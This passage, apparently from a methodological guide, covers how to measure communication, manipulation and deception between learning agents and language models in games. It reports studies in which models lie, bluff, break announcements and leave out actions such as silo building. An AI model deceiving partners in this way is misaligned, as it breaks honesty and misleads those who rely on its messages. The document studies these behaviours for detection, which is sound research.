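Each probe needs a control probe that gets all the same inputs except the messages. These inputs include the pool, the turn number, who went first and any offers that both agents can see. The difference in accuracy between the two probes is the messages' contribution. The turn number is important because agents may use delay as a signal. Without it, the control would be less accurate, and the difference would overstate the messages' contribution by including information conveyed by the delay.

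The probe for offers needs a second twin that also gets the sender's values. If the messages improve on this twin's predictions too, they convey something about the offer that doesn't follow from the values. If they don't, the sender may only be describing what it likes, and a translator should be wary of rendering its messages as proposals. The same comparison works for intentions if the twin gets both the values and the current offer. For example, a message that still predicts a refusal after the tester has accounted for the sender's values and offer may be a threat to walk away. The tester can check this, as with other threats, by making the partner defy it.

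## Telling communication from manipulation and deception

A sender that would lose by revealing information may withhold it, as agent A did when it masked its proposals. It may also fail to do so and send informative messages that leave it worse off. In a mixed-motive game, the tester therefore has to check who gains from the messages as well as what they convey.

Noukhovitch and colleagues studied this question with a game on a circle. The sender sees its target, which is equally likely to be any angle, and sends one message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an angle. The receiver's own target lies b degrees further round the circle, and each agent loses one point for every degree between the chosen angle and its own target. The agents have the same target when b is 0, but when b is 180 their losses always add up to 180, so one agent can gain only what the other loses.

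A receiver that learns nothing from the message can only guess, so its distance from either target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, and each agent loses 90 on average. Messages are the only way the agents can exchange information in this game, so an average loss below 90 for either agent shows that the messages carry information.

The researchers trained neural networks at seven values of b, using a vocabulary of up to 256 symbols, and searched 100 training settings for the lowest combined loss at each value. That loss rose in proportion to b, and when b reached about 120 degrees, information transfer became erratic and negligible. The 120-degree figure is an experimental result for these networks, not a calculated limit.

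### A receiver that reads too much

In a second version, the sender's message was a single number that could take any value. At 120 and 150 degrees, the receiver came close to its own target, while the sender usually lost about b, more than it would have lost by sending noise. Combined losses were lower than with symbols, so communication looks better if judged by that total alone.

The combined loss can't be used to tell which agent an angle favours. At b = 120, for example, it is 120 for every angle on the short arc between the two targets.

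| Outcome at b = 120 | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Receiver chooses the halfway point | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Receiver hits its own target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Poor but even-handed code | 85 | 85 | 170 | 14,450 |

Noukhovitch and colleagues propose adding the squares of the losses instead. If the receiver's choice is x degrees from the sender's target, the sum is x² + (b − x)², which is smallest when x is half of b. They offer this sum as a heuristic for choosing between training settings, but it can't show whether both agents benefit from communicating. In the table, it ranks the third row slightly above the fourth, although the sender in the third row does worse than it would with silence and both agents in the fourth do better.

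They therefore also require that both sides benefit from communication, a condition taken from the study of animal signals. At b = 120, this holds if the chosen angle is between 30 and 90 degrees from the sender's target. A tester can discard the runs that fail this condition and rank the rest using the squares. High causal influence can't replace the condition, because a receiver that exploits the sender relies on the messages as heavily as one that cooperates.

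The researchers describe the one-sided outcome as manipulation by the receiver, but the cause may be an ordinary training problem. The sender's network had to learn the average and the variance of the number it sent. When it learned the logarithm of the variance instead, far fewer runs were one-sided. Some runs with symbols had also been one-sided. A tester who finds that an agent does worse than it would without communication should check whether the agent has learned properly before blaming the channel or the payoffs.

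### What mutual gain leaves out

The condition is easy to meet when the bias is small. At b = 60, both sides gain even when the receiver always hits its own target, because the sender's loss is 60, which is still less than 90.

A bigger problem is that the condition concerns payoffs and ignores honesty. Suppose a seller falsely claims that another buyer is waiting, the buyer pays at once, and the price doubles the next day. Both have gained, the buyer by luck, but the seller lied. Conversely, a seller who warns a buyer that a pump leaks may lose the sale and end up worse off than if it had kept quiet, though neither has manipulated the other.

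The following game shows how weakly payoffs and honesty can be related. It is adapted from one in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Peter Lewis (not the David Lewis of the signalling game). The greenhouse has the same three equally likely soils as before, but the sensor now belongs to a company that sells treatments, and a grower decides what to buy. Water is the right remedy for dry soil, and a salt remover is the right remedy for salty soil. The right remedy is worth 10 to the grower and 2 to the company. An all-purpose treatment works on either problem and is worth 8 to the grower and 10 to the company. Leaving healthy soil alone is worth 10 to each, and every other choice is worth nothing to either.

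| What the sensor reports | Grower's average | Company's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| "Dry or salty", or "healthy" | 8.67 | 10 |
| "Dry" or "salty", naming the wrong problem two times in nine, or "healthy" | 8.67 | 10 |
| The exact truth | 10 | 4.67 |

The code that includes lies passes the test of mutual gain, but the exact truth fails it because the company does worse than if it stayed silent. After hearing "dry", the grower is 7/9 sure that the soil is dry, so water is worth 7.8 on average and the all-purpose treatment is worth 8. The grower therefore buys the all-purpose treatment, as it does after the vague but truthful "dry or salty". Because the lying code and the vague code lead to the same purchase and the same payoffs in every round, the only way to tell them apart is by the grower's beliefs.

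### What counts as a deceptive signal

The best-known formal definition of a deceptive signal comes from Brian Skyrms's 2010 book. A message misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if it misinforms systematically, in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis explain that Skyrms measures the benefit and the harm against what each side would get if the receiver knew the truth. The definition doesn't require intentions, so it can apply to fireflies, bacteria or small neural networks. To use it, a tester has to estimate the receiver's probability for every state before and after the message, and compare both agents' payoffs with those in rounds where the receiver knows the state.

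On this definition, the vague sensor deceives. When the soil is salty, the message "dry or salty" raises the probability of dry soil from 1/3 to 1/2. The company earns 10 instead of 2, and the grower earns 8 instead of 10. The same happens when the soil is dry, so the sensor deceives in 67% of rounds. The lying sensor deceives only when it names the wrong problem, which happens in 15% of rounds.

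Fallis and Lewis use a shell game to show why this result is hard to accept. A ball is hidden under one of three cups. A player who lifts the third cup and finds nothing raises the probability of each of the others from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up, but the player has learned something and has not been misled. Fallis and Lewis would call a message misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. One measure of inaccuracy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. For salty soil this is 1.58 bits before any message, 1.00 after "dry or salty", and 2.17 after a false "dry", so the lying sensor misleads the receiver while the vague one only withholds information.

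Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver suffer, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good. But they require the sender's gain to explain why it keeps sending the message. In one of their games, a misleading message gives the sender a payoff of 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. An uninformative message would give it 12, so a sender that misleads may just be making a mistake. A tester who uses their definition has to measure how accurate the receiver's beliefs are, then check whether the message benefits the sender enough for training to preserve it. The lying sensor counts as deceptive because no other strategy would earn the company more, although telling the vague truth would earn it just as much.

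Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, attacks Skyrms's definition from another direction, with cases of perfectly cooperative signalling that count as deceptive under it.

Under a different criterion, proposed by Peter Godfrey-Smith, a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the code were it more common. A tester could apply this by making the sender use the message more often, letting the receiver adapt, and checking whether its response changes. As Fallis and Lewis read the criterion, it misclassifies two signals in a game like this one. Even if the sensor always reported "dry" for salty soil, the grower would keep buying the all-purpose treatment, so the lie would not count as deceptive. If the sensor correctly reported "salty" more than eight times in nine, the grower would switch to the salt remover, so the truthful report would count as deceptive. *Deception in Sender–Receiver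 Games* adds games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without stopping the transfer of information.

Bluffing is the difficult case for Fallis and Lewis. Some female fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adapted to how often this happens, the signal only rules out the possibility that no female is nearby. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that such a signal is not deceptive, but in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they propose a new account of what signals mean, on which the mimic does mislead. The same difficulty arises with trained agents. A receiver that has learned exactly how often its partner bluffs has correct beliefs on average but still loses to some of the bluffs.

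### Scoring one message on four scales

A tester can report what happened without settling this dispute. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) separates lying, deception and damage, which the definitions above combine. Whether a message is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of its words and on what the sender believes. Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe, and damage on what the receiver then earns. The lying sensor's "dry" is a lie and deceives the grower, but it does no damage in Sobel's sense, because the grower would have bought the same treatment after a truthful "salty".

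Sobel also judges deception against a different baseline: the beliefs that another available message would have produced, rather than those the receiver held beforehand. "Dry or salty" is therefore deceptive if the sensor could have sent "salty" and been believed, but not if its only other message is "healthy". A tester who uses this baseline has to list the other messages the sender could have sent and measure the effect of each.

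Separating what the words mean from what the sender believed gives four scales.

| Scale | What to find out | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional content | whether the message is true in its usual sense | judges compare the words with the recorded state |
| Sender | whether the sender believed it, and what it wanted the receiver to think | what the sender had observed, its private plan, or its own label |
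| Receiver | whether its beliefs became more or less accurate | its stated probabilities before and after, or the bets it accepts |
| Outcome | what each side gained or lost | replays with no message and with the truth |

Scores on the first two scales can differ because an honest sender may be wrong. Sobel describes an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether its speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors affected whether people called the statement a lie, and the speaker's belief mattered most.

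The scales can disagree in almost any combination:

| Message | Content | Sender | Receiver's beliefs | Receiver's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken sensor reports dry soil | false | believed it | less accurate | worse |
| A sensor always adds 0.05, and the receiver subtracts it | false | knew it was false | accurate | no harm |
| "Nobody has ever returned one of my pumps", from a seller who has never sold one | true | meant to mislead | less accurate | worse |
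| "Another buyer is waiting", before the price doubles | false | knew it was false | less accurate | better |

Only the pump seller would pass a fact-check, even though the seller intended to mislead. Averaging the four columns into one honesty score would hide information the tester needs to decide, for example, whether to repair the sensor or distrust the sender.

The first scale, truthfulness, may not exist for invented codes. Their meanings are as interchangeable as the letters in the cup game, and Sobel shows that the same behaviour can therefore count as truthful under one assignment of meanings and dishonest under another. A tester can call a symbol a lie only if something else has fixed its usual meaning, such as an earlier cooperative game between the same agents. Without a fixed meaning, the tester can still measure the receiver's beliefs and both sides' payoffs.

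### Lies that players labelled themselves

The sender's scale is usually the hardest to fill in. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues did so by asking the senders. They collected messages from people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players representing seven European powers negotiate in private, reveal their moves at the same time, and can break any agreement. Senders marked each message as truth or lie, and recipients marked whether they suspected a lie.

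The data cover 17,289 messages from 12 complete games. *PU-Lie* (2025), a later study of the same games, puts the share of lies at about 4.5%, or nearly 800 messages. For example, the player of Italy wrote, "I believe every single message I've sent you all game has been truth," and marked the message as a lie.

These labels record what the sender thought it was doing and whether the recipient was suspicious. They don't establish that a statement was false, and a recipient who suspected nothing may still have ignored the message. Some messages have no label.

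Peskov and colleagues found that a program using the conversation so far and the balance of power between the players could predict lies nearly as well as the recipients did. Matching the recipients is a modest standard, since most players find deceptive offers hard to recognise. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that labels every message truthful is right 95.5% of the time but never finds a lie.

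The share of lies in the test sample also affects how good a detector looks. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests detection on 1,000 of these messages, 80 of them lies. Suppose a detector catches half of all lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful messages. In that sample, 47% of the messages it flagged would be lies, but at the original rate of 4.5% the figure would be 32%. The same study sorts the lies by type and finds that "deceptive moves", the type closest to a dishonest offer, make up less than 1.7% of all messages, which leaves fewer than 300 examples for studying bargaining.

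### Language models in Diplomacy and similar games

Researchers who study language models often infer the sender's scale from its role or its moves, but roles are a weak guide. In Werewolf, hidden wolves try to keep the villagers from discovering them, but a wolf can say many true things. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of the game in Chinese, warns that role labels do not establish whether a statement is true.

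Comparing an agent's messages with its moves is a better test for deception than reading the messages alone. *Age of LLM* (2026) checks each message in a two-player war game against what its sender did in the same half-turn. An automatic classifier labelled about 28% of messages from losing players near the end of the game as bluffs. The models announced 48% of their missile launches outright but mentioned the preparatory step of building a silo much less often than other routine actions. A tester who scores only the messages would miss this omission because it involves no false statement. The study doesn't claim that the models withheld this information deliberately.

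Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) focus on the receiver's scale in an experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. They ran 20 trials of each method, with the small model Mistral-Small playing all the other powers. Lying and apologising improved the others' attitudes much more often than reasoning or appeals to fairness or empathy.

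This shows that the lies affected one small model's stated attitude. The trials covered a single round of negotiation, so they don't establish that Turkey gained anything or that the others moved their armies differently. The apologies, which the researchers called "sincere", are also ambiguous because the model was following an instruction to apologise.

Winning is weak evidence of successful deception. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, succeeded mainly because of better strategy rather than its messages. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 games of *Among Us*, a game of hidden roles. In those games, language models equivocated more than they lied outright, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

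Agents can cooperate even when many of their announcements are false. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five identical models split a restaurant bill equally, which gives each player an incentive to order the expensive meal. Each model made a private plan, announced an order and then chose its meal.

| Group | Announcements broken | Meal usually ordered | Average payoff |
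|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | cheap | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | expensive | 2.00 |

The Llama players announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which earned them almost the full 3.00 that a group gets when everybody orders cheaply. A tester who compares only announcements with actions would find the two groups equally dishonest, although one earned much more than the other. Most of the broken announcements also contradicted the private plan, so they were not last-minute changes of mind. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is itself generated text and may not reflect the process behind the model's choice. To find out whether the announcements deceived anybody, the tester would also have to ask each player, just before it ordered, what it expected the others to do.

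## Checking whether a message keeps its meaning when the game changes

A tester who has watched the Llama players split restaurant bills could write a dictionary in which announcing the expensive meal means that the player will order the cheap one. This dictionary would predict their orders well in that game, but it might fail if each player paid for its own meal. Most dictionaries of agents' messages come from a single game, and anyone who uses them in another game assumes that the meanings stay the same.

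### Carrying a decoder from one game to another

A decoder is any rule, such as a dictionary or a trained probe, that turns a message into a guess about what the sender saw. To test whether meanings carry over, the tester fits one decoder to the log of game 1 and freezes it. The tester fits a second decoder to part of the log of game 2, then scores both on the rest of that log.

Suppose a pump is equally likely to be sound or leaking. An inspector sees which it is and sends a buyer the message A or B. In game 1, the buyer wants a sound pump, and the inspector earns a point whenever the buyer chooses correctly. The inspector sends A for sound pumps and B for leaking ones, so the first decoder is always right in game 1.

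| What the inspector sends in game 2 | Decoder from game 1 | Decoder from game 2 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for sound, B for leaking | 100% | 100% | the code stayed the same |
| A for every pump, or nothing at all | 50% | 50% | loss of content |
| A for leaking, B for sound | 0% | 100% | change of meaning |
| The reversed letter three times in four | 25% | 75% | some of each |

In the second row, the inspector's letters no longer carry information, so no decoder can recover any. In the third row, the letters still carry 1 bit, but their meanings have changed and the first decoder misreads them. The drop from the first decoder's score in game 1 to the second decoder's score in game 2 measures how much content was lost, and the gap between the two decoders' scores in game 2 measures how much the meaning changed. A tester with only the first decoder could mistake a new code for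 a breakdown in communication.

An inspector might stop sending messages because it now earns a commission on every sale. It might instead reverse its code, using A for leaking pumps rather than sound ones, because the buyer is now a repair shop that wants only leaking pumps. In that case, A may have meant "buy it" all along, and a decoder that predicts the right purchase instead of the pump's condition would score 100% in both games. If the inspector had kept A for sound pumps, the decoder for the pump's condition would still work and the one for purchases would score 0% in the new game. The tester should therefore try both decoders before reporting that a meaning has changed.

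A change in the odds can also look like a change of meaning. Suppose a careless inspector picks the right letter three times in four in both games, but in game 2 nine pumps in ten are sound. The old decoder is right 75% of the time. A new one scores 90% by always answering "sound", because even after B the pump is sound three times in four. The scores differ even though the inspector's habits haven't changed. The tester can avoid this by keeping the odds fixed, or by fitting and scoring both decoders on equal numbers of sound and leaking pumps.

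### Changing one feature at a time

If the two games differ in several ways, the tester can't tell which difference made a decoder fail. Four features are worth varying separately.

| Feature | A change that leaves the others alone | Why the messages might change |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | the inspector earns a commission | the sender wants a different outcome |
| Partner | another buyer with the same payoffs takes over | the code belonged to the old pair |
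| Repetition | the pair plays once instead of ten times | the sender has no reputation to protect |
| What the receiver already knows | the buyer can see the pump's service record | the sender can leave out what the buyer can see |

Once the service record is visible, the inspector might start using the letters to describe something else, such as the pump's power. Measured with a decoder for leaks, the messages would seem to have lost content, even though they carry as much information as before. With language models, the tester should also keep the game's wording the same, since a new story can change the models' behaviour even if the payoffs don't change.

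A change in payoffs can shift a message's meaning without reversing it. Blume, Lai and Lim point out that if a biased sender has only the words "Low" and "High", the range each word covers depends on the bias. In the greenhouse, the cut between the two words is at 0.30 when the bias is 0.10, and at 0.10 when the bias is 0.20. A decoder from the first game turns "High" into 0.65, the midpoint of the word's range in that game, but the midpoint in the second game is 0.55.

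In the first game, the messages reduce the average squared error by 63% compared with always guessing 0.5. In the second, a new decoder reduces it by 27% and the old one by 15%. Of the 48-point decline, 36 points come from lost content and 12 from the change of meaning. An outsider who knows the usual meanings of "Low" and "High" can still tell which end of the scale each word covers, but not where the boundary is.

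### How people gave meaning to empty symbols

People can build a code from meaningless symbols quite quickly. Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental evidence on the evolution of the meaning of messages*, had groups of six senders and six receivers play 20 rounds, with new random pairs each round. Each sender was equally likely to be type 1 or type 2 and could send A or B. Both players got a 70% chance of winning a dollar if the receiver chose act 2 for type 1, or act 1 for type 2. One player might take A to mean type 1, which called for act 2, while another might take it to mean act 1. Everyone could see what senders of each type had sent in earlier rounds.

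In the first round, receivers chose correctly 48% of the time, no better than guessing. That rose to 65% in round 5, 74% in round 10, 88% in round 15 and 95% in round 20, averaged over 15 groups. Eleven of the groups were perfect in the last round. In a stricter version, the researchers gave each player a private set of labels for the messages, so no symbol could stand out to everyone. The three groups that played it also began at chance and all reached 100%.

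Communication developed much less when players couldn't see the history. Blume, Lai and Lim describe later experiments in which players without a history had 60 rounds instead of 20. These players reached about 80% with two types. With three types, only three of ten sessions achieved full communication.

Based on these figures, agents that keep learning after the game changes may have a new code partly in place within five rounds. A transfer test should therefore score the opening rounds of game 2 separately, because an average over the whole log mixes what the agents already knew with what they have learned since the change.

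*Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 2001) describes a second set of experiments, in which the interests of senders and receivers only partly agreed. The experiments used four kinds of incentive, and messages with and without an established meaning. People communicated under all four incentives, but the researchers report "significant deterioration and recoding" of the meanings that messages had at the start. Deterioration and recoding seem to correspond to the two failures in the pump example, loss of content and change of meaning.

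A condition the researchers call partial common interest best predicted what people would communicate. It holds, roughly, when the types fall into groups that both sides want to tell apart. The data never contradicted it, though its predictions were coarse. More ambitious theories, which predict a single equilibrium, each failed in some games, and sometimes people didn't reach an equilibrium at all.

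One of these failures shows why a tester shouldn't infer a loss of content from the payoffs alone. Blume, Lai and Lim illustrate the incentives with a game they call Mimic, in which the two types are equally likely and the sender's payoff is listed first.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Type 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If messages revealed the type, the receiver would answer type 2 with act 2, and that sender would get −1. It could get 1 by copying type 1's message instead. When both types send the same message, the receiver earns 1.5 on average from act 1 or act 2, and 2 from act 3. In every equilibrium, therefore, the receiver always chooses act 3 and the sender has no influence.

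People facing incentives like these behaved differently. Type 1 senders identified themselves, and this outcome was remarkably stable. With the payoffs above, it could last only if receivers chose act 3 after the other message, although act 2 would have earned them one more point. This may be the "sucker behaviour" by receivers that the researchers report. In an earlier version of the study, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1997) say that the outcome was stable when messages had literal meanings, and that players kept to those meanings. A decoder from a fully cooperative game could still work here, even though the theory predicts 50%.

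*Communication without common interest* (2020) also found partial communication between people whose interests did not coincide, though the signals in its experiment cost something to send, so they were not cheap talk.

### Senders that learn from rewards

Calvano and colleagues asked what happens when the sender is a simple learning program instead of a person. It plays a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with K equally spaced states and K messages. Like Condorelli and Furlan's programs, it learns from what its messages have earned, and it occasionally sends a random one. The receiver doesn't have to learn, because Calvano and colleagues assume that it always knows the sender's current habits. It chooses the best response to them and ignores how its choices affect what the sender will learn.

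When the two sides have the same interests, babbling cannot last. Suppose the sender uses one message slightly more often for low states. The receiver then responds to that message with a slightly lower action, which suits those states better, so the sender uses the message for them even more. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender's habits settle and random messages are rare enough, the two sides are guaranteed at least a certain share of the benefit of full information, and this share approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

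With 21 states it is 98%, and all 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling settled, with none falling below that figure. Full revelation never emerged under these settings, even in runs that began with it. The receiver responds cautiously because some messages are accidents, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

This guarantee covers the value of the messages but not their full content. The worst language it allows for 21 states gives the middle state its own message and groups the states on each side into sets of one, two, three and four. That language provides 98% of the benefit but carries only 2.99 of a possible 4.39 bits, or 68%. The guarantee also doesn't determine which symbol goes with which states, so two runs of the same game may need different dictionaries. The sender learned to use messages in their usual sense in simulations where some receivers took them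 at face value, or where the sender was slightly penalized for departing from the usual meanings.

A biased sender's code, as mentioned earlier, never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove this for any bias of more than half the distance between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 for 21 states. They show that if the sender did settle, it would have to be near an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium is unstable:

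1. In any equilibrium, a biased sender has to lump states together. If it uses one message for each group, some messages are left over.
2. The sender transmits a leftover message only by accident, from any state with equal probability. The receiver learns nothing from it and chooses the middle action, 0.5.
3. Some state wants an action close to 0.5. With a bias of 0.2, this is state 0.3. In one equilibrium, the two lowest states share a message and the other 19 share another, which brings the action 0.55. State 0.3 does better with a leftover message, so the sender starts using one and the equilibrium breaks down.
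4. The sender could avoid having leftovers by using several messages at random for the same group. But if one of them drifts towards the group's higher states, the receiver responds to it with a higher action, those states use it more, and the drift grows.

The proof doesn't describe what the sender does instead. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, one or more groups of states at the top of the scale stayed fixed. In each state below them, the sender kept switching to the message used for a higher state. The message previously used for the lowest state fell out of use, the receiver came to treat it as an accident, and the sender then began using it for states near the middle. The same message therefore meant different things at different times, although the game never changed and the receiver always understood it.

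If the pump inspector reversed its code halfway through the log, a decoder fitted to the whole log would score 50%, and a tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the messages were meaningless. The transfer test therefore needs a control that applies the old decoder to later messages from game 1. If the decoder fails there too, the change of game doesn't explain the failure.

The result depends on the receiver keeping up with the sender. It still holds when the receiver has to learn, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slow receiver would get less informative messages. When Condorelli and Furlan had both sides learn, most pairs settled into an equilibrium, so conflicting interests are not enough to keep a code changing forever.

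### Hard-to-read numbers in four games

Language models start with English and a good deal of knowledge about games. Buscemi and colleagues had pairs of identical models play four games in which each player could cooperate or not. In Harmony, cooperating is always the better choice. In Snowdrift, each player would rather let the other clear the road, but if neither does, both get nothing. The other two are Stag Hunt, where cooperating means hunting the stag, and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used four older models, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt made each agent either cooperative or selfish.

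In the main condition, the agents were prompted to send each other a message of ten numbers. The controls were games without messages, games with messages in English, lists that the models wrote when asked for random numbers, and random lists from a program. There were 26,880 games in all, each with one or ten rounds.

| Model, game and pair | Cooperation with numbers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
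| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, one selfish agent | 34% | 49% without messages |
| GPT-4o, Stag Hunt, one selfish agent | 35% | 52% without messages |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish agents | 53% | 2% with English |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Stag Hunt, two selfish agents | 59% | 4% with English |
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, one selfish agent, last of ten rounds | 19% | 53% with English |
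| DeepSeek-V3, Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish agents, last of ten rounds | 96% | 18% with English |

The first four rows cover single-round games with decimal numbers, and the last two average over all kinds of number. In GPT-4o's single-round games, messages made little difference in Harmony and no detectable difference in Snowdrift. No pattern held for all four models. The rows that use English as the comparison don't establish that numbers raised or lowered cooperation, because the English messages may have caused the difference.

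Repeating the game also affected cooperation, and the effect differed between models. Among selfish pairs using English in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rose from 2% in single-round games to 50% in the last of ten rounds, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 33% to 18%.

Numbers can change play even if receivers get no information from them. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59% of the time when they received a program's random numbers and 95% in the other conditions. But it made no difference which random numbers a receiver got. In single-round games, the researchers found that receivers' choices depended on the particular numbers in 0 of 53 combinations of model, game and personalities when a program generated them, compared with 21 of 60 when models sent them as messages and 23 of 57 when models wrote them as "random".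 Chance alone would produce about three. Receivers were therefore about as likely to respond to a model's numbers when they weren't intended as a message as when they were.

Buscemi and colleagues found no decodable code in the numbers. The models mostly repeated figures from the payoff table. In single-round games, GPT-4o's most common number was 5 in Harmony, 3 in Snowdrift, 4 in Stag Hunt and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each is the amount each player gets if both cooperate, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is a penalty.

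A mapping from messages to actions learned in Harmony would fail in Snowdrift. When one GPT-4o agent was cooperative and the other selfish, the most common exchange in Harmony was a row of 5s from each, and both cooperated. In the most common Snowdrift exchange, the selfish agent sent a row of 5s, the payoff for leaving the work to the other player, and refused to clear the road. A broader rule, that agents send the payoff they are aiming for, fits both games but doesn't reliably predict what they will do. In 18 of 50 Stag Hunt games, the cooperative agent sent 4s and received 3s. It then hunted stag in nine of those games and hare in the other nine.

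The four games also came with different stories. The prompts for Harmony and Snowdrift made clear which choice was cooperative, and the Prisoner's Dilemma used penalties instead of rewards. A cleaner test would keep one story and add 10 to every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The models would be copying the table if the 5s became 15s, but the number would have some meaning of its own if they stayed 5s.

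### Stable content or a new meaning for each game

When a message has a different effect in a new game, receivers may be using the same content differently. Or the content may depend on the game, so that the same symbol is a different message in the new one. Blume, Lai and Lim connect the second view with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words have no fixed meaning and that one should look at how people use them.

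Some observations can help to decide between the two.

| Observation in game 2 | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The sender uses messages as before, but the receiver acts differently | stable content |
| The old decoder works once the tester adds the new payoffs to its inputs | stable content, under a wider rule |
| Receivers who know the new payoffs respond well from the first round | stable content |
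| Only a new decoder works, and receivers start at chance | content relative to the game |
| The old code returns as soon as the agents go back to game 1 | content relative to the game |

The pallets and parcels are a clear case of stable content, since "left" always indicated the sender's door and only the receiver's best response changed. "Low" and "High" are harder to classify. One could say that "High" always means "towards the top" and that a sensible receiver allows for the bias, or that the word covers a different range in each game. Both descriptions predict the same messages and actions once the agents have settled, but they differ in the first round after the bias changes from 0.10 to 0.20. A receiver that reasons from a stable meaning and knows the new bias can lower its response to "High" from 0.65 to 0.55 at once. One that has only learned what "High" meant in the old game will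 need many rounds to make the same adjustment.

For agents that share a language before they play, it seems better to start by assuming that messages keep their meaning across games. People in the 2001 experiments kept the literal meanings in some games where it cost them money, although they gave messages new meanings in others. For invented symbols, the evidence favours the view that meaning depends on the game. People had to build each code from nothing, and the learning senders with a bias couldn't keep a code even within a single game.

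The models' numbers keep only part of their meaning when the game changes. They still stand for quantities, but what the receiver can learn from a "5" depends on where 5 appears in the payoff table.

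## Measuring understanding between agents that negotiate in ordinary language

When agents negotiate in English, an observer can read every word and still not know whether they have agreed on a plan or will keep to it. In one game about buying resources, an agent wrote that it was "leaning toward" buying fiber, and its partner replied that it was thinking of quantum and silicon. The two plans seem compatible, but the first agent had just written in its private notes that its partner had lied in the previous round, and it went on to buy quantum and silicon too. Together they asked for more than was available, and both earned nothing.

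The game comes from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, in which Yao, Zou and Hawkins measured how much talking helps language models agree on a joint plan and carry it out.

### A game with a known best plan

Two agents buy resources from a shared supply and use them for private projects that earn points. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own total over a game of four rounds. In each round, the agents send up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the supply holds, the round is void and neither earns anything. After each round, each agent learns its own reward and what its partner bought.

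In one of the published scenarios, the supply is 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each agent has a budget of 18, pays 1 for wood, 1.5 for stone and 3 for gold, and may buy at most two of the three resources.

| Agent A's projects | Points | Agent B's projects | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stone | 9 | 3 stone and 1 wood | 9 |
| 3 stone and 2 gold | 4 | 2 stone | 4 |
| 2 gold and 1 wood | 1 | 3 gold | 1 |

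Either agent could earn 27 points if it had the whole supply and ran its best project three times. The pair can earn at most 29, when one agent takes 9 stone and the other makes 2 points from what is left. The researchers measure goal conflict by dividing the most the pair can earn by the sum of the two individual maxima, here 29/54, or 0.54. At a ratio of 1, both agents can earn their maximum at the same time. The experiments used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

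Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in all six possible pairings, including with copies of themselves. The researchers also varied whether the agents kept the same partner and the same projects from round to round. Each pairing played ten games in each of the 12 conditions, for a total of 720 games, or 2,880 rounds.

The first baseline for the pairs was a single agent that could see both sides' projects. The experiment used only scenarios that every model had solved at the first attempt in this single-agent setup, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain why a pair misses the best plan. In the second baseline, pairs of the same model played without talking.

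### What talk added

Efficiency is the pair's reward as a share of the most it could have earned. Each cell gives the result without talk and then with it, for pairs of the same model.

| | Strong conflict (0.5) | Some conflict (0.8) | Compatible goals (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 18.0% → 63.2% | 29.0% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 87.2% |
| Valid rounds | 21.8% → 69.5% | 33.0% → 81.2% | 61.5% → 91.2% |
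| Rounds with the best joint result | 7.5% → 33.0% | 19% → 54% | 39.7% → 70.2% |

Void rounds count as zero, so dividing the first row by the second gives the efficiency of the valid rounds alone. Under strong conflict, it rose only from 83% to 91%. About 39 of the 45 points that talk added came from having fewer void rounds. To avoid a void round, the agents only have to say how much each will buy, as the delivery robots only have to name a door. They don't need to understand what the other side wants or why. (Nor does the no-talk baseline separate the content of the messages from the effect of having any text at all, which takes the controls with irrelevant text described earlier.)

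The low share of best joint results under strong conflict is weak evidence of misunderstanding. In the stone scenario, the outcomes are as follows.

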